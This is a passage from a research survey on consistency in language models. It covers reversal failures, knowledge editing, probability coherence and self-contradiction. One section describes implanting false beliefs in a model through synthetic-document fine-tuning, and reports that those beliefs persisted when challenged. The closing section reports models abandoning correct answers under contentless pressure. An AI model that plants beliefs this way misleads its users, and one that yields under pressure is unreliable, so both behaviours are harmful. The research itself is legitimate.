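The columns stand for Alice and Bob in the question, and the rows for Alice and Bob in the answer. The forward fact sets the bottom-left entry, and the identity sentences set the two on the diagonal. No sentence sets *x*, the support that "Bob" gives to the answer "Alice". The nuclear norm of this matrix is

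$$\sqrt{3 + x^2 + 2\,|1 - x|}$$

which is about 2.24 at *x* = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at *x* = 1. The preference for a small norm therefore fills in the return path. Without the identity sentences, the diagonal entries are free as well, and the norm is smallest when all three are zero.

The remedy is less reliable in a real language model. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on 100 randomly paired names, and including sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" had no effect on reversals. Rewording these as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeating each forward fact six times raised accuracy from zero to about 50%. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but only 10% when they were three tokens long. The model also partly learned the shortcut of answering that the wife of Bob is Bob.

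The reworded sentence never mentions Bob, so it doesn't state the reverse fact. But it trains the model to produce "Alice" in reply to a question about a wife, which is much closer to the test. The two wordings are equivalent in the one-layer theory, so the theory doesn't explain why only one works.

### Remedies that train the other direction

Most other remedies make the model predict A from B during training. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same total computation.

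Masking hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the model to restore them. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which was trained to fill gaps, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two forms of masking. One trains a model like BERT to fill a blank using the words on both sides. The other gives an ordinary left-to-right model a copy of the sentence with blanks, followed by the complete sentence. The table gives accuracy on reversed questions.

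| Facts | Ordinary training | Copy with blanks first | Filling blanks from both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract relations, trained from scratch | near 0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Nonsense comparisons | near 0% | 16.7% | 60.2% |
| Fictional celebrities | near 0% | 45.0% | 86.4% |

The last two columns use different models for the nonsense words and celebrities (Gemma 3 4B and BERT-large), so the gap between them isn't due to the training method alone. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never masked the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0% throughout. Masking evidently works because it sometimes makes the model predict that name.

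Showing a model a fact in both orders works for that fact but does little for facts not shown in both. The set of abstract relations contained 20,000 facts, and the models saw all but 200 of them in both orders. Those examples were ample evidence that the relations are reversible, yet after ordinary training, accuracy on the remaining 200 was still near zero.

Lampinen and colleagues get around this by prompting a model with the training documents to write out reversals and other inferences, which they add to the training data. On the celebrity facts, this worked about as well as putting all the documents in the prompt. Deductive closure training applies a similar idea to logical implications in general.

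Masked diffusion models start from a text made up entirely of blanks and fill it in gradually. They suffer much less from the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on masked text, the usual explanation, is only part of the reason, because learning to fill in "___ is Bob" doesn't teach a model to fill in "Bob is ___".

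In their one-layer model, the word "Bob" at position *j* adds

$$\alpha_{i,j}\, Y_{\text{Alice},\,\text{Bob}}$$

to the score for "Alice" at a blank in position *i*. The number *Y* is the same wherever the words stand, so the model can reuse what it learned from one arrangement in the other, as long as its attention α still reaches "Bob". Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average. The proof rests on a statistical assumption that they don't claim holds in practice, but two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, behaved in ways that fit the theory.

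Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the curse to inconsistent and entangled representations of concepts. They overcome it by changing the model's architecture, without using reversed text or masking.

### One fact or two entries

A model that answers in both directions may still have stored each direction separately rather than as one fact. In Jeon and colleagues' equation, *Y* for Alice given Bob and *Y* for Bob given Alice are separate numbers. Masking trains both because it sometimes hides one name and sometimes the other.

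Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of the same separation in trained models. They recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered and found that the activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse. They then trained a linear classifier to tell whether a difference in activity came from a fact and its reverse or from two other facts. In left-to-right models, the classifier couldn't distinguish reversals from unrelated facts. In models that fill in blanks, it mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same entity.

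This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The distances come from only 20 facts, and a linear classifier would miss a more complicated link between the two directions. We would also expect some distance because the model is about to write a different name in each case. But if the entries are separate, correcting one later could leave the other unchanged, and answers that used to agree would then contradict each other.

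### How recent models do

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question ran in the same direction as the article and 74% when it ran the other way. Reasoning narrowed this gap from nine points to two.

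The gap is far smaller than GPT-4's on celebrity parents, but this doesn't show that newer models have learned to reverse facts. The two tests use different facts, and many facts on Wikipedia probably appear in the training data in both orders, though obscure facts are less likely to. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of pages, but without reasoning it could recall only 63.3% of those, compared with 84.6% for the most-read fifth.

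On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models know the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it. That doesn't quite follow, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question using only the forward link. For example, one question asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If Oasis is among the options, the model can recall where Oasis first played and match that to the question. Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting a model propose candidates and check each one.

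Direction may be only one of several features of a question that affect recall. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, note that a model trained on "The capital of X is Y" may complete "The capital of X is" but fail after "The capital of X:". They trained one model on facts in five such forms and another on the same facts only as statements. They then taught both models the same new facts, all as statements. Both models recalled the new facts about equally well from statements, but their results differed sharply on the other forms. A model can therefore learn how to retrieve facts through a form of question before it learns the facts.

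### Consequences of an edited fact

A fact's reversal is its simplest consequence, but most facts have others. If a developer edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also place the tower in Italy and stop recommending it to visitors to Paris. Researchers call such consequences *ripple effects*. RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, tests for them. It checks, among other things, whether a model can combine the new fact with other facts, whether the edit holds when a question uses another name for the subject, and whether unrelated facts about the subject stay the same.

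According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that edit the weights directly got fewer than half of the ripple effects right, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. The reversal experiments showed the same contrast between weights and prompt.

Diffusion models might do better here, given their advantage on reversals. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tried 100 of the edits and found that diffusion models scored within or above the range of two left-to-right models. But the benchmark scores an edit's consequences only when the edit itself succeeded, which left between 18 and 99 edits depending on the model and method. If only the easy edits succeed on a model, its score could be misleadingly high.

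Edits also spread to facts that should stay the same. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) found that edits affected facts well outside the intended topic, and partly predicted which ones from the overlap between the model's internal representations of different facts. In *RippleBench* (2025), Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues studied *unlearning*, the attempt to remove knowledge from a model. Removing virology, for example, may make a model worse at questions about allergies. All eight methods they tested on dangerous biological knowledge did the most unintended damage to closely related topics, and did less as topics became less related.

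### Implanted facts

A new fact can spread much further if the model learns it from varied documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, a direct edit of the weights, and training on 40,000 documents written by a model as if the fact were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

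They then gave the model tasks to which the fact was relevant. For the cakes, these included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating its maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. After prompting or training on documents, the answers mostly fitted the false fact, unless the falsehood was blatant. Direct edits rarely had this effect.

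Some of this spread may be recall rather than inference, because the documents elaborated on a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, including some of its consequences. Slocum and colleagues also found that the variety of the documents mattered a great deal, and that training only on paraphrases of the description generalised less well. But some of the tasks were remote from anything in the documents, and training on a false law of gravity changed the model's estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

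The methods also differed in how well the beliefs survived a challenge. When Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, prompted models often went back to the truth, but models trained on documents mostly kept the implanted belief. Longer reasoning made little difference. One reasoning model acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice and still settled on 450°F.

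Claims that contradict basic science were less stable. After training on documents claiming that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, the model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the same law, it identified the law as false.

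## Whether stated probabilities obey the laws of probability

A model that is unsure of two claims can reasonably affirm both and deny their conjunction. Uncertainty does not excuse inconsistency when the model states probabilities, because the laws of probability constrain how those probabilities relate to each other.

| Relation | Constraint | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Rain: 70%. No rain: 70%. |
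| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | Rain: 30%. Rain and wind: 40%. |
| Disjunction | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | Rain: 30%. Wind: 40%. Both: 10%. Either: 80%. |
| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | Rain: 50%. Wind if it rains: 60%. Both: 50%. |
| Total probability | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) | Rain: 50%. Delays if it rains: 60%. Delays if it doesn't: 20%. Delays: 50%. |

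P(B given A) is the probability of B, supposing A is true. Whether a model adopts that probability for B after learning A is a separate question about belief revision.

### Dutch books

The classic argument for obeying these rules involves betting. Suppose a forecaster gives both rain and no rain a 70% chance, and will pay $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and the same for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.40. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses $0.40 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. If her two probabilities summed to less than one, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from her instead.

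The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti called probabilities coherent if no one can make a Dutch book against them, meaning a set of bets, priced by those probabilities, that guarantees a loss for the person who holds them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that breaking any of the basic laws of probability makes a Dutch book possible, and obeying them all rules one out. So the probabilities stated for a finite list of events are coherent exactly when a single probability distribution could have produced them all.

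Philosophers dispute whether exposure to a guaranteed loss makes incoherence irrational. The forecaster can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of every bet would guarantee her a profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that strict coherence can require certainty about logical truths that no one has worked out. A forecaster who is 50% sure that some enormous number is prime is therefore incoherent, although she may be judging her evidence sensibly. Neither objection matters much for testing language models. The tests use the possible profit only to measure how inconsistent the probabilities are, so nobody needs to place the bets, and they check relations simple enough for any competent forecaster to see.

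### First tests

Fluri and colleagues checked forecasts from two OpenAI models in 2023. The table shows how often the violation score exceeded 0.2.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

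GPT-4 did much better on everything except Bayes' rule, but the rows aren't directly comparable. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of 0.04 is enough to exceed the threshold, while the probabilities of an event and its complement have to miss a sum of 1 by 0.2.

They then told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations on complements fell to 2.9%, but those on rewordings rose to 17.3% and those on Bayes' rule to 68.6%. Each increase comes from only five sets of questions, so the increases are weak evidence that the fix did harm. But they do suggest that the fix didn't make the model more coherent in general.

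Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy weather and cold weather on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that must equal zero, including

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

The first sum has equal numbers of plus and minus terms, and sums of this kind tended to stay near zero. The second has one more plus term than minus terms, and sums like it came out too high. Sums with two extra plus terms were even further off. Human judgments show the same pattern. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

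### Putting a price on incoherence

To compare violations of different rules, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* measures each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee from it. It treats a model's forecasts as prices in a market where a trader can change the price of a claim from *p* to *p*′. The trader then earns log *p*′ − log *p* if the claim is true and log(1 − *p*′) − log(1 − *p*) if it is false.

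Let *F*(*x*) be the forecast for a claim and *F*(¬*x*) the forecast for its negation. The trader moves the first price to *q* and the second to 1 − *q*, and chooses the *q* that earns the same amount whether or not the claim is true. That guaranteed profit is

$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{F(x)\,(1 - F(\neg x))} + \sqrt{(1 - F(x))\,F(\neg x)}\right)$$

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, this comes to

$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.4} + \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.6}\right) \approx 0.01$$

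and the trader's prices are about 0.45 and 0.55. A model fails a check if the profit is 0.01 or more. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of one by 0.1, but they allow a profit of about 0.057. The higher figure makes sense, because a 1% chance for the negation implies odds of 99 to 1 on the claim, while 89% implies only about 8 to 1.

By this standard, o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, failed the complement check on 58% of questions from prediction markets and 52% of questions based on news articles.

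Coherence would be more useful if it predicted accuracy. The *Brier score* measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The table shows how strongly each kind of violation was associated with a worse Brier score across forecasters built from eight models.

| Check | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
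|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Complement | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Disjunction | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The overall correlations are somewhat higher than those between the Brier score and the models' error rates on MMLU (0.55 and 0.38). But the results vary a lot between individual checks, and the number of forecasters was small. More capable models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't show that removing incoherence would improve the forecasts.

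A program called *ArbitrageForecaster* takes a question, generates a related one such as its negation, asks the model to forecast both, and returns an arbitrage trader's corrected price for the original question. It can then repeat the process, using its corrected forecasts in place of the model's. With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, the program reduced violations of the checks it corrected for, and more rounds reduced them further. It did not reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks.

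### Coherent and wrong

Part of the reason may be that removing an incoherence guarantees only a small gain. Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth. The forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 show how little this can mean:

| Forecasts | Total squared error if the claim is true | Total squared error if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.610 | 0.410 |
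| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.405 |

The corrected pair is better in both cases, but only by 0.0025 per question. The guarantee applies only to the pair as a whole. If the claim is true, lowering its probability from 0.5 to 0.45 makes that forecast worse.

Coherence requires only that stated probabilities be consistent with each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% but is still coherent.

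A forecaster can pass some checks without considering the question. Answering 50% to everything satisfies the rules for complements and total probability, so any training method that rewards coherence alone risks teaching a model to do this. These answers fail the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. That may help explain why the conditional check was a better guide to accuracy than the complement check.

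### Finding the best Dutch book

Checking one rule at a time can miss a conflict that involves many answers. Andrews and Sarkar instead search for the most profitable Dutch book against all of a model's answers at once.

They begin by listing the outcomes that the questions distinguish. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's probability for event *i*, and let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens under outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. A bet of size *b*ᵢ on event *i* costs *b*ᵢ*p*ᵢ and pays *b*ᵢ if the event happens, and a negative *b*ᵢ is a bet against it. The measure of incoherence is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee with total stakes of one:

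$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The inner part is the bettor's profit under the worst outcome, and the outer part maximises that profit over the possible bets. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. The maximum is zero if and only if the probabilities are coherent.

In one case, a model had to forecast a stock's return for the next day, measured in standard deviations. It gave a 0.4000 chance of a return between −1 and 0, a 0.3833 chance of one between 0 and 1, and a 0.8167 chance of one between −1 and 1. The two parts sum to 0.7833, so the whole is 0.0334 too high. A bettor can buy a third of a unit of each part and sell a third of a unit of the whole:

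| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Received for the whole | 0.8167 / 3 = 0.2722 |
| Paid for the parts | 0.7833 / 3 = 0.2611 |
| **Profit** | **0.0111** |

If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a unit on one of the parts and pays out a third of a unit on the whole. If it falls outside that range, none of the bets pays out. The bettor's profit is 0.0111 per unit staked either way.

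The number is also the smallest *d* for which the model's answers can be made coherent by changing each one by at most *d*. Here, raising both parts by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 makes them coherent.

### Large differences in coherence, small ones in accuracy

Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-date pairs from late 2025. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. An event is any set of one, two or three of these ranges, which gives 14 events. The model saw the stock's returns for the previous 60 days but not its name, and answered each question in a separate session.

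The average guaranteed profit across 15 models ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundred times as much. Brier scores, which measure accuracy, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and 32 in accuracy. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

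The contrast is real, but the task makes it look larger than it is. Daily stock returns are close to unpredictable, so a good model can score only slightly better than the others. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who knew only that distribution would score about 0.205, which is in the middle of the observed range. The Brier score also averages over all 14 answers, while the guaranteed profit depends on the answers that are least consistent with each other.

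Incoherence rose when questions linked two stocks or two days, such as whether both stocks would fall sharply. Adding events can never lower the maximum profit, so the number of questions alone could explain some of the increase. To rule this out, the researchers compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were connected. The more closely connected sets were still less coherent.

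### The effect of how the question is asked

Some further experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, so the effects may differ for others. In one, Andrews and Sarkar added an irrelevant note from the person asking. Most notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70%. Incoherence increased most, up to about tenfold, with a note expressing optimism and one in which the person said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%".

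A note could change a model's forecast without making it incoherent. If optimism made the model expect higher returns, the model could raise its probability of a gain and lower its probability of a loss by the same amount. But moving every answer towards 70% would be incoherent, because an event and its complement can't both be 70% likely.

Adding relevant information to the prompt didn't always reduce incoherence. Incoherence fell when the prompt included how often past returns had landed in each range, but it rose when the model was told to count them itself or when the prompt included a news headline about the company.

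When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, incoherence fell to about the size of rounding error. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently produce coherent probabilities when the prompt includes all the events it has to reconcile, but users who ask one question at a time don't get that benefit.

Other models may not use the extra context when related questions share a request. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, for example that a passage supports "yes", supports "no" or is inconclusive. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from one by 0.064 on average, and by the same amount when one request contained all ten questions about an item.

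The results also depend on how the probabilities are obtained. Li and colleagues compared two methods on the same questions, using Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning switched off, and measured how far the probabilities of a statement and its negation were from summing to one. The average error was 0.122 when the model wrote down its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers used the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". The written probabilities tended to sum to more than one, and the token probabilities to less. In 196 of 480 pairs, the token probabilities made "no" the more likely answer to both the statement and its negation. Researchers who use only one of these methods can't tell whether they have found a property of the model or of the method.

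### Inferring a hidden cause

The newest models do well on simple sums, so Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used the harder rule of total probability. One question gives a model conflicting reports about whether a textile plant will close, along with the track records of the sources. The model has to infer from these how likely it is that one newspaper, the *Vigoum Gazette*, is a careful source. With the correct probabilities, the rule gives

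$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 \approx 0.307$$

The first product is the chance that the newspaper is careful times the chance that the plant closes in that case. The second is the chance that the newspaper is careless times the chance that the plant closes in that case. Potash asked for each of the five numbers in a separate session and compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. The rule matters for systems that would answer some questions by averaging over possible explanations, such as Scientist AI, which the research organisation LawZero has proposed.

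GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent of seven models, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. All seven were close to perfect when the prompt stated every probability and the task was a plain calculation. Gaps were largest when the evidence was verbal ("most sources are careful") and the claim had several parts.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate noise from lasting incoherence. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's gap mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, while Gemini's stayed away from zero. Averaging over several wordings would therefore reduce GLM's gap much more than Gemini's.

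For every model, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when it was further from the answer implied by the model's other probabilities. Some of this is inevitable, because two different numbers can't both be right. The implied answer was closer to the truth in 39–49% of cases, so neither was reliably better.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably make models more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and came third. These models differ in many other ways, but Potash also found no relation between reasoning length and coherence when comparing different wordings of the same question.

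### People and noisy samples

Psychologists have known for decades that human probability judgments are incoherent. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read a description of a woman named Linda and rated it more probable that she was a feminist and a bank teller than that she was a bank teller.

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 a set of 78 questions that 553 Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election. The questions were about how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states.

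| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when the two candidates' chances in a state should sum to one | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Conjunctions rated above at least one of their parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of these rated above both parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |

The first row of the comparison favors GPT-5. The model had access to its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first. When it gave the second candidate's chances in a state, it could therefore subtract its answer for the first candidate from 100. Most of the conjunctions came after it had lost access to the single-state answers, which may be why it made more errors on them.

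One explanation of human incoherence, the *Bayesian Sampler*, is that people estimate a probability from a few remembered or imagined cases. Suppose someone recalls *N* days to judge how likely rain is. Since a few memories are weak evidence, she moderates her estimate as if she had also seen β extra rainy days and β extra dry ones. If the probability behind her memories is θ, her average judgment is

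$$\frac{N}{N + 2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

With *N* = 8 and β = 1, the average judgment is 0.8θ + 0.1. A 90% chance of rain becomes 82% and a 10% chance of no rain becomes 18%, so complements still sum to one on average. But three equally likely, mutually exclusive outcomes get about 37% each, for a total of 110%. Each judgment contributes an extra 0.1, and these extras cancel only if a sum adds as many judgments as it subtracts. Zhu and Griffiths found this pattern in both people and models.

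A rival theory is that people misread some of their memories. If they misread a share *d* of them, the average judgment is (1 − 2*d*)θ + *d*. This has the same form, so the averages alone can't distinguish the two theories. In both theories, the underlying probabilities are coherent and the incoherence arises when people turn them into answers.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that predicting text involves something like the Bayesian Sampler's inference. The models' repeated answers varied most when they were near 50%, as the theory predicts. But they acknowledge that a model that answered 50% to everything would produce the same pattern in the sums.

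Results from newer models only partly fit the idea that stated probabilities shift towards 50%. Jev gave single labels an average probability of 0.380 when it should have been 0.333, and gave "either of the other two labels" 0.624 when it should have been 0.667, so both shifted towards 50% by about the same amount. But the equivalent statement "not this label" got 0.674, which shows no such shift. In Potash's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be lower. Most of the incoherence in those tests varied from question to question instead of following a common direction.

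GPT-OSS-120B is even harder for the theory to explain. It gave identical answers in all five runs to 95% of the questions about stocks, and averaging the runs made its answers only slightly more coherent. Random sampling therefore explains little of this model's incoherence, though a fixed pull towards 50% could still be part of the explanation.

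## Contradictions within long answers and conversations

Models change position partway through long answers and conversations, even without new relevant information. Their earlier statements are part of the text they continue, which should help them stay consistent. A similar setup helped GPT-OSS-120B, which became almost perfectly coherent when a single prompt contained all 14 questions about a stock.

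### Two sentences for the same place in a text

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, asked four models to describe 30 people and things in the style of an encyclopedia. They then took each sentence of a description and tried to make the model contradict it:

1. Software extracts a fact from the sentence, such as a person's date of birth, and deletes the date.
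2. The model sees the text before that sentence and writes a new sentence that fills the gap.
3. A model compares the two sentences, explains whether they conflict, and then answers yes or no.

For example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, but when it had to fill the gap, it wrote that he was born in 1960. Wikipedia gives 1957, so both sentences were wrong. Both sentences were wrong in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, so picking one of them would usually not have fixed the error.

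Mündler and colleagues measured how common contradictions were by having people check the pairs from 360 descriptions. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

| Model | Sentences with a contradiction | Sentences per description | Contradicted sentences per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.0% | 11.3 | 2.1 |
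| Vicuna 13B | 22.9% | 7.3 | 1.7 |

GPT-4 had the lowest rate of contradicted sentences, but it also wrote the longest descriptions, so each one contained about as many contradicted sentences as the other models' descriptions. All four models date from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

A reader of the finished description would not have seen these contradictions, because it contains only the first sentence of each pair. The test is therefore more like repeated sampling than proofreading. It also misses contradictions between different parts of a description, such as a birth year in one paragraph and an incompatible age in another, because it only compares sentences written for the same place. Some of the conflicts may be noise, since the descriptions were sampled at temperature 1, whereas GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote the second sentences at temperature 0. An unlikely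 first draw could then conflict with the model's usual answer. But Mündler and colleagues report similar results at other temperatures.

Models can find many of these contradictions themselves. When ChatGPT checked its own pairs, 84% of those it flagged were contradictions, and it found 83% of all the contradictions. Vicuna's flags were correct 90% of the time, but it found only a quarter of the contradictions. The check needs no outside source, which matters because the researchers could not verify 35% of ChatGPT's contradictions using Wikipedia or a web search.

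Giving a model reference documents reduces contradictions but does not eliminate them. On 1,500 short factual questions, the checker flagged contradictions in 18.2% of ChatGPT's answers without documents and 12.7% with them. For Llama 2 70B, the share fell from 38.0% to 21.5%. The remaining contradictions often arose when the documents were irrelevant or lacked the answer.

### A choice the model never states

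A model can also change its position during a conversation without contradicting anything it has said. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested this with a version of Twenty Questions. One model secretly picked one of ten numbers or ten objects, and another model asked yes-or-no questions to identify it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation into a separate session and asked the first model what it had picked. That answer never entered the game, so it couldn't help the model remember its choice.

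In one illustration, the model's target changes from a polar bear to a panda. All its answers so far are true of both animals, so the other player cannot notice the change. Luo and colleagues call this *implicit inconsistency*. They use *external inconsistency* for cases where the model's answers in the game conflict. The table shows how often the target changed from one turn to the next, and in how many games a model judge found an open contradiction.

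| Model | Target changes, numbers | Target changes, objects | Open contradictions, numbers | Open contradictions, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% | 43% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% | 81% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% | 29% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% | 0% | 3% |
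| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% | 0% | 2% |

GPT-4o's target changed at least once in every game, but the model never openly contradicted itself, so a test based only on the transcripts would have given it a perfect score.

The most likely explanation is that the model had no stored choice. Only the text carries over from one turn to the next, and the text doesn't include a target. When someone asks for the target, the model has to produce one that fits the conversation so far, and several usually do. Consistent with this, the targets stopped changing when the researchers put the chosen target in the context.

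This doesn't explain everything in the table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning named a different number after every question. Even random choices would sometimes repeat the last number, so the 100% change rate may reflect a quirk in how the model handled the question. Reasoning increased the changes in two of the three models when they played with numbers, which Luo and colleagues tentatively attribute to overthinking. Another possibility is that, before each new turn, the software discarded the reasoning in which the model had chosen its number. The researchers also couldn't set the temperature to zero for some of the reasoning models, so part of those models' drift may be random.

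A training experiment with Qwen 2.5 14B suggests that changing the target and openly contradicting itself are largely separate problems for the model. Before training, it changed its target on 37% of turns and openly contradicted itself in every game. Ordinary fine-tuning on games without open contradictions cut the share of games with a contradiction to 14%, but the model still changed its target on 32% of turns. Penalizing the model for moving away from the probabilities it first gave the ten candidates cut target changes to 14% of turns, but every game still contained an open contradiction.

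On Tsujimura and colleagues' questions where every option is correct, size alone did not make models more consistent as the context grew. Further training on code and mathematics did make them more consistent but also led to more logical failures, so one kind of consistency again improved while another got worse.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* that some of the information that accumulates during a conversation should change a model's belief and some should not. In the guessing game, the other player's questions give the model no reason to switch targets, so every switch is a failure.

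### "Are you sure?"

A user can also put pressure on an answer without adding any information, most simply by asking "Are you sure?" *Certainty robustness* (2026) describes an earlier study that tried this on a range of classification tasks. Models often changed their answers, and their accuracy often fell.

Whether a challenge helps depends on what happens to right and wrong answers separately. Let *a* be a model's accuracy before the challenge, *f* the share of right answers it abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects. Its accuracy afterwards is

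$$a(1-f) + (1-a)c$$

so the challenge improves accuracy only if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

When challenged, a model that is right half the time keeps the same accuracy if it corrects wrong answers at the same rate as it abandons right ones. A model that is right 90% of the time has to correct wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it abandons right ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without any content made models abandon right answers. Neither these challenges nor asking the question again led models to correct wrong ones. If a model corrects no wrong answers, any right answer it abandons lowers its accuracy.

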